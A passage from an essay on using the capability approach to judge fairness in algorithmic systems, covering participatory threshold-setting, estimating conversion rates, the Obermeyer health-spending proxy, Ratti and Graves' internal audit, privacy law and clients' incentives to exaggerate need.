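The agency first has to decide what counts as capability, which Gajane and Pechenizkiy recognised as an obstacle in 2017. Grace may care most about going out and Hugh about cooking for himself. Lundgard would let the people affected decide, in five steps adapted from Murphy and Gardoni:

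1. Choose the relevant capabilities together with the people affected.
2. Choose indicators for each capability, which may include written testimony.
3. Convert the indicators to a scale from 0 to 1, unless people prefer to keep them in words.
4. Combine them into an overall measure.
5. Redesign the system until everyone reaches a threshold, and then raise the threshold.

On the job site, this could lead to a requirement that candidates can complete the test without difficulty and can contact a human recruiter. Participants might also conclude that the company shouldn't build the system at all.

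Lundgard suggests averaging as one way to do the fourth step, but an average can hide the problem the process was meant to find. A blind candidate who scores 1 for contacting a recruiter and 0.2 for completing the test has an average of 0.6, which would pass a threshold of 0.5. Setting a separate threshold for each capability avoids this.

Participation has its own weaknesses. People may not mention things they have learned to live without, a powerful company can hold a consultation just for show, and the process can be expensive. Lundgard replies that machine learning is a rich industry and can afford it, which is a reasonable answer for a large job site but less so for a small care agency. The agency could instead agree on a short list of things everyone must be able to do, and let clients decide how to use the rest of their care hours.

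### Estimating conversion rates

The agency could try to estimate conversion rates from its records, but records can reflect the obstacles people face as well as their needs. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, give the example of a widely used American algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It used health care spending to predict who was at risk, and rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Ratti and Graves explain that spending is a reasonable sign of illness only among people who can get care, which may depend on insurance, a stable income and a nearby clinic.

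They therefore want developers to explain which conversion factors people need to benefit from the system and how the design takes these factors into account.

They apply the questions to an imaginary company that delivers healthy meals to people with diabetes and uses software to select patients. The company may assume everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which some homeless people don't. Developers may also prefer clean electronic records to scanned ones, which are full of gaps and errors. If the scanned records come mainly from poorer areas, the software will have little data on the people who live there. A missing test result is also ambiguous, because the patient may have had no transport to the clinic, ignored medical advice, or monitored their own blood sugar carefully at home.

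Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit to find such problems. Developers first document how they built the system. Software then searches the documents for passages relevant to conversion factors, and ethicists or social scientists review what it finds. Finally, the reviewers and developers discuss how to change the design. The reviewers may also use ordinary measures of group fairness to see whom the system excludes.

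This is a sensible way to find a bad proxy before it harms anyone. But the search may miss assumptions that the developers never wrote down, such as the one about the freezer, unless the reviewers think to look for them. The audit also has no fixed pass mark, and the company can ignore the results because Ratti and Graves intend the audit to go beyond what the law requires. Publishing the results or bringing in outside auditors would make them harder to ignore.

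A threshold would make this calculation more manageable too. Ratti and Graves suggest that the company could guarantee everyone one nutritious meal a day. It would then have to find out who can't get such a meal, without estimating exactly how much each patient would gain.

### Sensitive data and false reports

Estimating conversion rates often requires information about disability. Some philosophers who favour resources object to capability because a measure sensitive to people's differences may require invading their privacy. The European Union's data protection law forbids organisations from processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of health or social care. American law generally forbids employers from asking applicants about disabilities before making a job offer. A care agency can therefore often obtain the information it needs, while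 an employer may be unable to.

Sometimes there is no need to collect this information. A job site can make its test work with screen readers without finding out who is blind. When a decision does depend on individual needs, the agency can ask how long Hugh takes to get dressed instead of asking for his diagnosis. His answer reveals less about him and is closer to what the formula requires.

Clients also have an incentive to exaggerate. If Hugh persuades the agency that his rate is 0.25, he gets 12 units instead of 10. If Grace instead claims a rate of 0.5, she gets 15 hours and Hugh gets only 7.5 units. If both halve their rates, they get the same hours as if they had told the truth, so a client loses only by being honest when the other exaggerates. A threshold doesn't remove the incentive, because clients can still get more hours by claiming to need more to reach it.

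The agency could send someone to assess each client, but intrusive checks may humiliate people and discourage some from asking for help. Help in kind is less open to abuse, since hardly anyone would pretend to need a ramp or a screen reader. Extra hours of care are easier to abuse because almost anyone could use them. The agency also has an incentive to overestimate conversion rates, because it can then claim that everyone has reached the threshold with fewer hours. Clients should therefore be able to see their estimates and appeal to someone outside the agency.

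### After the decision

Some errors show up only after people have received their care. If the agency gives Hugh 24 hours and later finds that he has 12 units of capability, it can work out that his rate is 0.5 units per hour and correct the split. Auditing outcomes is probably the best protection against bad estimates.

But the agency will usually observe what Hugh does, not everything he could do. Suppose he spends some afternoons at home by choice, so the agency records only 8 units. It will then estimate his rate as one-third and give him 22.5 hours, leaving Grace with less time because Hugh prefers to stay home. Asking clients what else they could have done would help, though their answers would be less certain than a record of what they did.

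An audit may also miss the people a system turned down. The meal company can follow the patients it selects, but it also needs to know which of the patients it rejected would have benefited. One remedy is to choose at random among borderline cases and follow up everyone, including those who were not chosen.

Care can change a person's conversion rate. London and Heidari treat a person's characteristics as fixed during an interaction, though they recognise that practice can change them. Suppose Hugh spends some of his hours relearning to dress himself, and his rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The agency could then give him about 17 hours and Grace about 13, and each would have nearly 13 units instead of 10. If the agency applied the constraint week by week, it would overlook this gain and might discourage the practice, because Hugh can do less while he is practising. Aguilera and colleagues' model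 could represent the gain, since people's actions in it affect their later conversion factors, but someone would still have to estimate how much each hour of practice helps.
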